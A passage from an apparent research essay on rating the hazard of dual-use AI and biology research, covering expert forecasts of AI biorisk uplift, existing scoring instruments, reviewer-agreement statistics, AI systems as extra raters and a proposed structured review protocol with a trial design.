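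Righetti then supposed that AI increased the share of science graduates who could make a virus such as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. In this scenario, the number of capable people rose about 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because he thought the newly capable people were much less likely than trained biologists to try. His 90% range for the 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

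Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and filled in their own numbers. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. They had first read a draft with Righetti's figures, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Even so, in several cases two reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap, meaning that each thought the truth was very unlikely to lie in the other's range.

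Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted molecular biology tasks in a laboratory, some with language models and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did. The language models also helped less than most forecasters had expected.

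Experts expected AI to master the written test much later than it did, and then overestimated how much AI would help at the laboratory bench. The second mistake is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that chatbots greatly improved novices' scores on biology tasks, because those tasks were done on a computer. It also gives some support to Group B in the malware workshop, who doubted that success on puzzles would carry over to real operations. That support is limited because hackers work on computers in both settings, whereas biologists have to handle living material. The trial also tested only the models available to its participants at the time.

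### What a bias towards slow progress does to a rating

Suppose an expert accepts the survey's two figures and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will have the virology capability in the year in question. The expert's overall estimate of the annual risk is then:

0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.3% = 0.42%

If the capability already exists, the same expert's figures imply a risk of 1.5%, 3.6 times as high. An expert who understands biology and terrorism well may still rate the hazard far too low solely because of a mistaken belief about AI.

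The mistake about usefulness has the opposite effect. In this example, the two errors cancel if the capability adds only a tenth as much risk as the expert thought, since 0.3% plus a tenth of 1.2% is also 0.42%. That would be luck, so it is safer to record the two judgments separately and use a benchmark result to correct one and a laboratory trial to correct the other.

Outdated beliefs about AI can lead a reviewer to rate the hazard of an AI paper too low or too high. If a paper only outlines a new way to attack industrial control systems, a reviewer who thinks few people could turn the outline into working code will rate the hazard low, and will be wrong if a public AI model can write the code. If another paper presents a tool that finds software flaws automatically, the same reviewer may call it a major step for attackers, not realizing that public models already find the same flaws.

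### How long a rating stays valid

Ratings that refer to "current" AI go out of date quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by that October. The malware workshop concluded that current models raised the criminals' chance of success by five to ten percentage points, but "current" meant models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and within the year people were using newer ones.

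Risk estimates stay useful for longer when they are tied to a specific ability. The ransomware panel estimated the risk at five levels of task difficulty, so when a new model solves a harder task, anyone can look up the matching estimate without consulting the experts again. The biological survey's figure of 1.5% was also tied to a specific ability, and it became more useful once o3 had passed the test.

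These conditional ratings also become outdated, but for other reasons. Criminals change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p once stole and encrypted its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it, which changes the steps in the attack and the damage. Defenders may block the attack route a scenario describes. A benchmark also stops being useful once a model can solve the hardest task the panel considered, because the panel gave no estimates for more capable models.

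A rating is hard to update when the experts did not specify which capabilities they had in mind. The 272 experts in the Delphi study each gave a single set of probabilities for the five years to 2030. Some may have expected rapid progress and others very little. Because their answers don't show which, it is unclear whose estimates should change when a new model is released, or by how much.

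## Scoring instruments proposed for AI research and models

Several organizations have proposed instruments that split a hazard judgment into fixed questions, which makes the judgment easier to update. Most come from biosecurity. Different instruments rate AI tools, questions for a chatbot, research projects, and decisions to withhold a result. None has been tested nearly as extensively as the tools for assessing violence.

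### Rating biological AI tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created the Global Risk Index to rate AI tools made for biology, such as models that design proteins. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains the method. The researchers found 1,131 tools, most of them through a literature search, and judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities. They chose 57 of these, spread over eight categories. They assessed each tool's maturity, its availability and how much its capabilities could help someone cause harm, then combined the results into one score.

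The score places each tool in one of three bands. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools red (high concern) and 15 amber (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools are open source.

The researchers picked the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities and variety, so the result does not mean that 23% of all biological AI tools are dangerous. Zakaria gives no figure for agreement between independent assessors. The index also does not name the tools, which avoids giving attackers a list of the most useful ones but prevents outsiders from scoring the same tools and comparing results.

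An index like this goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. Automated web searches would find new tools, and a language model would read their technical descriptions and suggest which ones experts should review first. Developers could also enter a model's characteristics and release plans into a calculator and receive a "calibrated self-assessment of risk".

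Automated screening could reduce disagreement by treating similar descriptions alike. But a language model can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of tools, and its consistency would make the mistake harder to notice. The calculator can at best be calibrated to expert opinion, because nobody has records of how often tools with a given score contributed to harm. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

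A separate RAND instrument, from February 2026, scores the risks of AI-enabled biological design. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the instrument as having two components, one for the capacity of the person or group involved and one for the biological change they want to make. The description includes no figure for agreement between raters. Scoring the two components separately is useful because it would reveal when two reviewers agree about the biology but imagine different attackers.

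An attacker's capacity also depends on what other AI systems can do. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading language models as agents, able to take actions as well as answer questions. Many chose a suitable biological tool for a stated function about 80% of the time, but all did worse when the question described a realistic scenario. Agents could also operate two such tools, though most did so unreliably. If agents improve, a novice may be able to use a tool that once required a specialist, and the tool's risk score will then be too low even though the tool has not changed.

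### Sorting questions by danger

BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues published in July 2026, rates smaller units of information. It consists of 542 questions and requests that someone might type into a chatbot, sorted into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Refuse general users and remove the information from training data |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Answer only verified researchers |
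| Related biology | 144 | Always answer |

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. Consensus approval does not show how often the reviewers would have put a prompt in the same set if they had worked separately. That rate matters because developers use the sets as an answer key. If experts are evenly split over whether a prompt belongs in the first set or the second, a model that answers it for a verified researcher has made an error according to only half of them.

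Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is currently a gradient. To mark its safe side, they included prompts that mention risky topics but ask only for general or widely known information. A manual for reviewers of AI papers could likewise include pairs of similar papers, one on each side of the boundary.

### Questionnaires for research projects

The Dual-Use Quickscan is a free web questionnaire from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office for researchers who work with microorganisms. Its 15 questions cover the biological agent, the knowledge and technology involved, and the consequences of misuse (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, *Dual-Use Quickscan*, 2021). Researchers answer yes, no or unknown, with no points or weights. The more often they answer yes, the more likely the project has dual-use potential, and a single "yes" or "unknown" is reason enough to consult the institution's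 biorisk adviser. Fifteen noes make dual-use potential unlikely but do not rule it out.

This rule will send many harmless projects to the adviser. If a researcher with a harmless project has a 5% chance of answering "yes" or "unknown" to each of the 15 questions, independently, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The rule is acceptable as a first screen that leads only to a conversation, but it would be a poor basis for blocking publication.

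Each question comes with an explanation and examples from published research. A committee of researchers and safety experts commented on the wording and on whether anything was missing. Their comments may have made the questions clearer, but don't show whether two people would give similar answers about the same project. The website doesn't store answers, for security reasons, so the office would need a separate study to find out.

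RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has a more elaborate form for deciding what to publish. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out 26 questions, eight of which produce a risk score:

1. The project's lead researcher and study team score four questions on likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and four on consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
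2. They average each set of four and convert each average into an "anchored" score.
3. The two anchored scores point to a cell in a five-by-five grid, which gives the risk group: low, intermediate, high or critical.
4. Each group has a recommended action. Low-risk work proceeds normally. For intermediate risk, the researchers publish without hazardous details such as methods. For high risk, they share results only with people who need them. Critical-risk research should not take place.

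The center's leadership then weighs the benefits and makes the decision, and can consult an independent panel in difficult cases. The likelihood scores are better defined than most, because each corresponds to a range of probabilities adapted from a standard for US intelligence analysts. The consequence scores are weaker, because they come from researchers' answers to questions about matters such as preventing and detecting misuse, which Atanda and colleagues say may be beyond the researchers' expertise. Researchers may answer "I don't know" to these questions. Leadership is supposed to check the answers closely, but they are still the starting point for half of the score.

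Atanda and colleagues tested the questions on invented scenarios and real RAND projects, but report no figures for agreement. Teams fill in the form early in a project and again at the end, and reviewers check whether the two versions match. A match is weak evidence of reliability, because the same people complete both versions and can copy their earlier answers. These teams also have an interest in publishing their own work.

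### How an average can hide one severe risk

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes scoring AI papers for hazard using a list of possible risks, each weighted by how severe its consequences could be. Each peer reviewer would pick the risks that seem relevant to a paper and score their likelihood from 0 to 5. The conference would multiply each likelihood score by the risk's weight, add up the results for each reviewer, and average the reviewers' totals. A paper with an average above a set threshold could face rejection, review by an expert panel or stricter requirements.

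The table applies this method to two invented papers. Paper A has one severe risk, weighted 10, that only one of the three reviewers notices. Paper B has four minor risks, each weighted 1, and all three reviewers consider them very likely.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 10 × 4 = 40 | 4 × 1 × 5 = 20 |
| Second reviewer | 0 | 20 |
| Third reviewer | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 13.3 | 20 |

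With a threshold of 15, Paper B goes to the expert panel and Paper A passes. Averaging counts the two zeros as evidence that the severe risk is unlikely, but the second and third reviewers may not have thought of it. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that usually only one reviewer or committee raises a given concern.

RAND's disclosure form has a similar weakness, because one consequence score of 5 and three of 1 have the same average as four scores of 2. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes a related point about tests of AI systems. A system that performs very well on average can still have rare, severe failures. The average doesn't show these failures, which matter most when the worst losses are far larger than typical ones.

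A conference could avoid the problem by referring any paper that any reviewer scores high enough on any risk, but this would increase false alarms. If each of three reviewers mistakenly gives a high score to 5% of harmless papers, and their mistakes are unrelated, the conference will refer about 14% of harmless papers (1 − 0.95³).

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepted that its method could wrongly rate a dangerous model as low risk, but thought it unrealistic to apply strict standards to every paper. It suggested that publishers track false positives. Tracking missed hazards would be more useful but much harder.

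### A procedure for withholding results

Navaie proposes a code of practice for AI safety research in which publication is the default and anyone who wants to withhold something has to justify it. A committee makes the decision. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject, although companies may use their own safety team as the expert for less consequential claims. The committee fills in a template with five parts:

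1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is the harm, and how large would it be?
3. Would removing details or controlling access reduce the danger?
4. Which of four disclosure levels applies: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, or delayed release?
5. On what date, or under what condition, will the committee reconsider?

Any missing part is a reason not to approve the restriction. The committee members sign a public log recording what kinds of material they withheld, the disclosure level and the date for reconsidering the decision. If anyone challenges the decision, a new committee conducts a second review.

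A completed template would leave a much better record than a checkbox. If two committees reached different decisions, a reader with both templates could see whether they had imagined different attackers or disagreed about the size of the harm. However, the template has no scale for plausibility or harm, so one committee may call a scenario "plausible" that another would call "unlikely".

The second review will also provide limited information about agreement. Only half of the second committee must be new, its members may know what the first committee decided, and it meets only when someone objects. Contested cases are probably harder than average, which would lower agreement, while the shared members and the earlier verdict would raise it. No committee would assess papers that everyone assumed were harmless.

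Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79 from an audit of research practice in eight alignment papers. The raters did not score hazard, for which that level of agreement would be impressive. They used a rubric to score each paper 0, 1 or 2 on matters such as whether the researchers had released their code and whether another team had checked the main claim. They relied on what they could verify in the paper and linked material, and chose the lower score when in doubt.

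Raters should agree fairly well under those conditions, because they can usually find the answer in the paper. They may agree less about whether someone will misuse the code. Assessors of violent extremists, for example, agreed much better about past violent crimes than about planning for an attack. A hazard instrument would also need a different rule for doubtful cases. Choosing the lower score guards against giving researchers too much credit, but in hazard review it would let doubtful papers through.

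### How far the instruments are from mature forensic tools

The newer instruments have some of the features of established forensic tools, but none has all of them.

| | Mature forensic tools | Instruments for AI and dual-use research |
|---|---|---|
| Item definitions | A description of each item and its scores | Explanations and examples in the Quickscan; no definitions of the scores in the Montreal proposal |
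| Scoring manual | Standard | Instructions and a spreadsheet for RAND's disclosure form; a codebook for Navaie's audit, but not for hazard |
| Rater training | Workshops, often lasting days | Researchers fill in the Quickscan and RAND's form from written instructions |
| Reliability studies | Many, in research and in routine practice | A kappa of 0.79 for research practice, but no comparable figure for hazard |
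| Outcome validation | Comparison with convictions and hospital records | No records of harm to compare with |

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* is the closest thing to a reliability study of hazard ratings. Experts assessed student projects using questions from a US government guide and still disagreed widely. Fixed questions alone are evidently not enough to produce agreement. The Canadian evaluators who agreed closely on psychopathy scores also had shared training and regular discussion.

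Filling most of these gaps would take fairly little work. It may never be possible to validate the scores against outcomes, but two trained assessors could independently score the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index and publish a kappa for their agreement on the three bands. The estimate would be imprecise; a kappa of 0.6, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.78. It would still show whether a "red" rating reflects more than the opinion of whoever assigned it.

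*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for assessing how clearly companies report tests of their AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It does not rate hazard, but it covers whether a report states how much human graders agreed and whether it describes notable disagreements about what the results mean. Developers of hazard instruments could report both for their own ratings.

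### The objection that scores give false precision

A score of 3.4 out of 5 can be based on three people's guesses, even though it looks like a measurement. Combining scores makes them more misleading. The Montreal method, for example, counts a likelihood of 4 twice as much as a likelihood of 2, although a reviewer may have meant that the first risk was 100 times as likely.

Grids can also put very different risks in the same cell, a problem that Atanda and colleagues acknowledge, citing a 2008 analysis by Cox. Chances of 0.01% and 1% both receive the lowest likelihood score, yet for a harm of $10 billion the expected losses are $1 million and $100 million. The most worrying AI results will often involve events that are very unlikely but very severe. Atanda and colleagues advise special care with such events, including calculating the expected loss directly.

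Calculating the expected loss requires a probability, and there may be little evidence for one. Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie argues that AI alignment research cannot adopt such a target because it has no data on base rates and no clear list of the ways a system can fail. The code instead calls for stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse.

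The size of the false precision depends on how reliable the scores are. Under classical test theory, the typical error in a single score is:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.63, so a score of 3 is compatible with an error-free score from about 1.8 to 4.2. On many scales, that range would run from "publish with minor changes" to "withhold".

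The main reply to the objection is that leaving out the number does not remove the uncertainty. The synthetic biology experts' estimates of how much of their field could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%. If the researchers had only asked whether such work was "common", this disagreement might have stayed hidden. The phrase "no immediate threat" in the December cryptography announcements could hide disagreement in the same way.

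This is a good argument for asking reviewers for numbers, but not for publishing only their average, which also conceals disagreement. Reports should include each reviewer's score and range of plausible values, like the ranges the cybersecurity experts gave in the ransomware study. If three reviewers give a paper 2, 3 and 5, the average of 3.3 suggests moderate concern. With the separate scores, the organizers can see that they need to ask the third reviewer what the other two may have missed.

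## What a structured review protocol could achieve

A conference or laboratory could review AI results using a procedure that combines practices that have helped in other fields. Nobody has tested such a procedure as a whole, so the case for it depends on the evidence for each step, which ranges from randomized experiments to little more than common sense.

### The nine steps

| Step | What happens | Evidence that it helps |
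|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm scenario | The organizers write down who might misuse the result, how, against whom, and what those people can already do without it | Indirect |
| 2. Anchored items | Reviewers score a few fixed items, each with a description and an example for every score | Moderate, from other fields |
| 3. Independent ratings | Each reviewer rates the paper alone and gives reasons | Moderate |
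| 4. Concealed sponsor | Reviewers do not learn who asked for the review | Strong for the bias, none for the remedy |
| 5. Discussion | Reviewers compare reasons and put questions to the authors | Mixed |
| 6. Second rating | Each reviewer rates the paper again in private | Moderate |
| 7. Aggregation | The organizers combine the second ratings and keep the separate ones | Strong for consistency, weak for accuracy |
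| 8. Decision rule | A rule set beforehand turns the ratings into an action | Little |
| 9. Expiry date | A date or an event triggers a new review | Little |

A written scenario gives all reviewers the same attacker, target and baseline. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) base their risk estimates on such scenarios in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* recommends that review forms also include questions about what exactly could be harmed and by what mechanism. Neither paper tested whether its approach improves agreement between reviewers. The best reason to expect an improvement is that experts in the cyberattack studies often turned out to be answering with different assumptions. A fixed scenario can narrow reviewers' attention, so the form should let them add another.

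The most relevant evidence on fixed questions comes from journals. In *Structured peer review*, Malički and Mehmani (2024) studied 107 manuscripts at 23 journals that had begun asking reviewers nine set questions. The two reviewers of a manuscript made the same recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 31% at the same journals in earlier years. The journals did not randomly assign manuscripts to the new format, so something else may explain part of the rise. Reviewers agreed least about whether the statistics were sound (52%) and whether the data supported the conclusions (53%), the questions that need the most judgment. The set questions also led reviewers to cover more topics. Nearly all reviewers answered all nine, while the traditional reports that many also submitted covered four of the nine topics on average.

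Reviewers also need to know what each score means. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about a nine-point scale for grant proposals. The professors then matched four short descriptions to scores. Those who watched the video chose the right score 74% of the time, with an ICC of 0.89, compared with 35% and 0.61 for those who didn't. Experienced reviewers did no better than novices. But the descriptions were copied word for word from the scale's definitions, so the trial measured knowledge of the scale more than judgment of proposals.

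Other results are less encouraging. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation to get either feedback on their own scoring or only a general report, and the individual feedback did not improve agreement (*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*). *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial in which journal reviewers who used a self-taught course found more errors, but the gain did not last. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, 19 trained reviewers used a purpose-built manual to judge the quality of medical reports, but agreed on the overall verdict only 47% of the time, with a reliability of 0.39. Reliability for single items ranged from 0.09 to 0.89, so organizers should test each item before relying on it.

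Reviewers should rate the hazard alone before discussing it, because anyone who speaks early or has high status can influence the others' ratings. *Mapping variation* recommends private reflection for this reason, citing research on group decisions in general.

The experiment on adversarial allegiance showed that experts' scores can shift depending on which side they think has hired them. It did not test whether hiding the sponsor prevents this, but reviewers can hardly favor a sponsor they cannot identify. A laboratory's own staff will always know who is asking, so hiding the sponsor would require an outside organizer to choose and pay the reviewers.

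Discussion lets reviewers correct misreadings and share knowledge that only one of them has. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a national funder whose reviewers seemed to agree more after discussion. Only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best final scores had been in the top 25 beforehand. Patients and other non-scientists had joined for the second phase, so discussion alone did not cause all of these changes, and nobody knows whether the second list was better. A private second rating at least lets reviewers change their minds, or keep their original view, without embarrassment.

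### How many reviewers a panel needs

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the individual error. If a single reviewer's ratings have reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Reliability of one reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers | Twelve reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
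| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

If one reviewer's reliability is 0.4, three reviewers are enough for "good" reliability by the usual rule of thumb, and five for "excellent". If one reviewer's reliability is only 0.2, it takes twelve to reach 0.75. Improving the review form or the training is therefore often cheaper than recruiting more reviewers.

An experiment with intelligence reports illustrates both points. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, the US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for good analysis. Researchers in Melbourne asked 15 people who had marked university essays to score 64 reports on invented problems, using a detailed guide based on those standards. The raters trained for two hours and practiced together until they seemed to understand the guide the same way, then rated all the reports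 separately.

The ICC for a single rater was only 0.37, which shows that a rater can be unreliable even with training and a detailed guide. The ICC was 0.61 for the average of three raters, 0.77 for six and 0.90 for all 15. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts similar values from the single-rater ICC, but this is not an independent test of the formula because the researchers' calculation for groups relies on the same assumptions.

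One of the eight items was whether a report used visual information effectively. Raters agreed poorly on it, and dropping it raised the ICC for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the panel to six. Several raters complained that reports earned credit under the guide for having the right headings, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Reviewers who follow such a guide may therefore agree on features that matter little, such as headings.

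### Errors that reviewers share

The formula gives the consistency of the average rating, not its accuracy. If the reviewers all make the same mistake about a paper, averaging their ratings will not remove it.

Suppose ratings of many papers have a total variance of 10. Real differences in hazard account for 2, mistakes that all reviewers share for another 2, and each reviewer's own errors for the remaining 6. Real differences and shared mistakes both make reviewers agree, so the reliability of one reviewer is (2 + 2) / 10 = 0.4. Averaging the ratings of a larger panel reduces only the variance from individual errors.

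| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with the true hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Expanding a panel from five reviewers to twelve makes it look much more reliable but barely improves its accuracy. An organizer who sees only the ratings cannot tell how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

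AI hazard reviewers probably make many of the same errors, because they read the same news and often have similar training. In the forecasting survey, most of the biosecurity experts underestimated AI's progress in virology. Choosing reviewers from different fields may help. For factual questions, such as whether a public model can already do what a paper describes, running a test is better than asking more people.

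### Views that a panel misses

A small panel can also leave out a view that many experts hold. In the synthetic biology study, a quarter of the experts wanted to stop one project and an eighth wanted to stop another. *Mapping variation* works out how often a randomly chosen panel of five, the minimum for US institutional reviews, would include nobody who wanted to stop the project:

- If a quarter of experts hold the view, the chance is (1 − 0.25)⁵, or about 24%.
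- If an eighth hold it, the chance is (1 − 0.125)⁵, or about 51%.

A panel would need 11 members in the first case and 23 in the second to bring the chance below 5%. These figures are rough because they come from only eight experts. Two out of eight is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 65%.

A view missing from a panel may be wrong, but if no member starts with doubts, discussion tends to make members more confident in what they already believe. Organizers can reduce this problem without enlarging the panel by keeping a list of objections reviewers raised to similar papers and showing it to each new panel after the first rating. *Mapping variation* proposes supplying such "crucial considerations" as background.

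### Estimates and acceptable risk

Reviewers who want different outcomes may disagree about the facts or about how much risk is acceptable. A structured protocol can reduce factual disagreement that comes from missing information, vague terms or different baselines. It helps less when there is little evidence, for instance about how many people want to carry out an attack.

Two reviewers can agree that a paper will probably cause $1 million of damage a year and still disagree about whether to accept that damage for the sake of open research. Better information will not settle this disagreement, but a protocol can take the decision away from individual reviewers. They estimate the harm, and the conference or laboratory decides once, for all papers, how much harm calls for which measure. Authors then depend less on which reviewers they get.

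Even with a structured protocol, someone has to choose the threshold for acceptable risk. *Mapping variation* cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a risk level low enough that it assumes virtually everyone would accept it, and requires whatever measures are needed to get below that level. The paper acknowledges that misuse of research is much harder to model than a reactor accident. It also notes that reviewers need less agreement about the size of a risk when controlling it is cheap.

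### AI systems as extra raters

AI reviewers are cheap and fast, so a conference could add many of them to a panel. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find errors. The researchers inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and 12 AI systems reviewed the copies. Three AI judges, given a list of the errors, then decided whether each review had caught each error. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93.

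The AI reviewers also criticized the unaltered papers. A similar panel of three AI judges decided which of these criticisms were justified, without a list to consult, and the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Rating a paper's hazard is much more like this second task, so close agreement between AI systems on a task with an answer key does not show that they will be accurate, or even agree, on a task without one. The researchers also checked the judges against a person on only one paper.

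When AI systems do agree, their agreement may be worth little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers or model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

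Here c is the average correlation between the models' errors. It was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

Two later papers report the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two votes by a measure like Kohli's. They could make panels of five or seven models more diverse and slightly more accurate by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones, because the strong models had been making the same mistakes.

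AI systems look more useful for noticing problems than for voting on them. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, two of the best systems found 80% and 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, and their misses were almost unrelated, so together they would have missed only about 2%. A 471-word prompt that named the types of error to look for raised detection for all three models tested with it, but on the astrophysics papers it also raised the share of criticisms that were false from 1–9% to 17–27%. Giving an AI system a hazard checklist might likewise lead it to find more dangers and raise more false alarms.

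An organizer could have several different AI systems list the possible harms of a paper, and show the list to the human reviewers after their first rating. The reviewers could then see what they had missed, without the AI systems influencing their first judgment. If the organizer also wants the AI systems to rate the paper, the AI systems together should count as about two reviewers at most.

### One paper through the protocol

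Suppose a conference receives a paper on a tool that learns a person's writing style from 20 emails. The authors plan to release the code and the trained model. The organizers worry about fraud, so they write a scenario in which criminals who have broken into an employee's email account use the tool to send fake invoices to small companies. They compare this with criminals who use a public chatbot. The organizers estimate from police records that 2% of such attempts now succeed, with an average loss of $20,000.

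Five reviewers, who do not know whether the conference or an outside company asked for the review, work alone. On an anchored item for skill, 1 means that anyone can use the tool through a website, 2 that the user must run downloaded code, and 3 that the user must train a model. All five choose 2. They then estimate how many attempts a year would use the tool and what share of those would succeed. The added harm is:

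attempts × (success rate with the tool − 2%) × $20,000

| Reviewer | First estimate | Added harm per year | Second estimate | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 attempts, 3% succeed | $2 million | Unchanged | $2 million |
| B | 10,000 attempts, 2.5% succeed | $1 million | 20,000 attempts, 2.5% succeed | $2 million |
| C | 5,000 attempts, 3% succeed | $1 million | Unchanged | $1 million |
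| D | 20,000 attempts, 3% succeed | $4 million | Unchanged | $4 million |
| E | 10,000 attempts, 12% succeed | $20 million | 10,000 attempts, 4% succeed | $4 million |

In the discussion, the reviewers learn that E had compared the tool with messages that criminals write themselves. D points out that the released code can run automatically, which persuades B to double the estimated number of attempts. The highest estimate was 20 times the lowest before the discussion and is four times the lowest afterward. The mean falls from $5.6 million to $2.6 million, but the median stays at $2 million because one extreme estimate barely affects it.

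The conference had set its rule before the review. If the median estimate is below $500,000, it publishes the paper unchanged. If the median is between $500,000 and $5 million, it publishes the paper, but the authors give the trained model only to researchers whose identity they have checked. If the median is above $5 million, the paper goes to specialists. It also goes to them if any reviewer's second estimate is above $10 million, so that a serious concern is not lost in the median.

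This paper falls into the middle group, as do all five second estimates, so the reviewers' remaining disagreement doesn't affect the decision. A simple vote could have gone differently. Suppose D cares most about open research and would publish everything, while C dislikes any added fraud and would reject the paper. C would then have voted for the strictest measure despite expecting the least harm.

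The restriction expires after 12 months, or sooner if a public chatbot does as well on the authors' test. The expiry matters because all the estimates depend on the 2% baseline. If a chatbot released last month already succeeds 3% of the time, then by the estimates of A, C and D, the result adds no harm. Those three reviewers would all have been wrong for the same reason, and a larger panel using the same baseline would not have helped.

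### The missing trial

A randomized trial could show whether the protocol works. The trial would need about 160 papers. Of these, 120 would be borderline, meaning that earlier reviewers had found them worrying but not obviously dangerous. The other 40 would be 20 pairs with a known answer, each consisting of a plainly harmless version of a paper and a version with an added hazard, such as working code for an attack that defenders have since blocked. The audit of AI reviewers used the same method, but with errors instead of hazards. No reviewer would see both versions of a paper.

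The organizers would assign reviewers at random to one of two arms. In the unstructured arm, three reviewers read each paper, answer the conference's usual question and give an overall rating from 0 to 10, and the organizers average the three ratings. In the structured arm, three reviewers follow the protocol for each paper and give an overall rating on the same scale at the end. Both arms should get the same amount of time per paper, because otherwise the structured arm might do better only because its reviewers worked longer.

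Reviewers who have talked to each other will agree more, whether or not they are right. The organizers should therefore have two separate panels rate every paper in each arm and compare their ratings. This requires 12 reviews per paper, or 1,920 in total, which 240 reviewers could complete by taking eight papers each. A third arm that uses the form without the discussion would add 960 reviews and show whether the discussion improves the ratings enough to justify holding it.

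The main measure would be the ICC between panels on the borderline papers. If structure doubled the reliability of a single reviewer from 0.2 to 0.4, the ICC for panels of three would rise from 0.43 to 0.67, and a trial of this size would detect the difference about three times in four. The organizers should also record:

- how often two panels reach the same decision, with kappa and the full table of counts
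- how often panels rate the hazardous version of a pair above the harmless one
- how many plainly harmless papers they would restrict
- how well reviewers forecast events that will happen within a year, such as whether a public model will match a paper's result
- how many hours each review took

Researchers testing a review protocol should name the main measure in advance, because percent agreement and kappa can support different conclusions, as they did in Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature* reviews.

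The protocol would succeed if it met three conditions. It would have to raise the ICC on borderline papers, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase that excludes zero. Its panels would have to order the pairs at least as well as the unstructured panels. The share of harmless papers they restricted could rise by no more than, say, five percentage points. If agreement rose but the ordering of the pairs did not improve, the protocol would have made reviewers more consistent but not detectably more accurate. If panels agreed on the estimates but still made different decisions, the organizers would need a clearer rule about acceptable risk. Even a clear success would not show that the protocol prevents harm, because the trial would not follow what happens after publication.

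### Time, delay and secrecy

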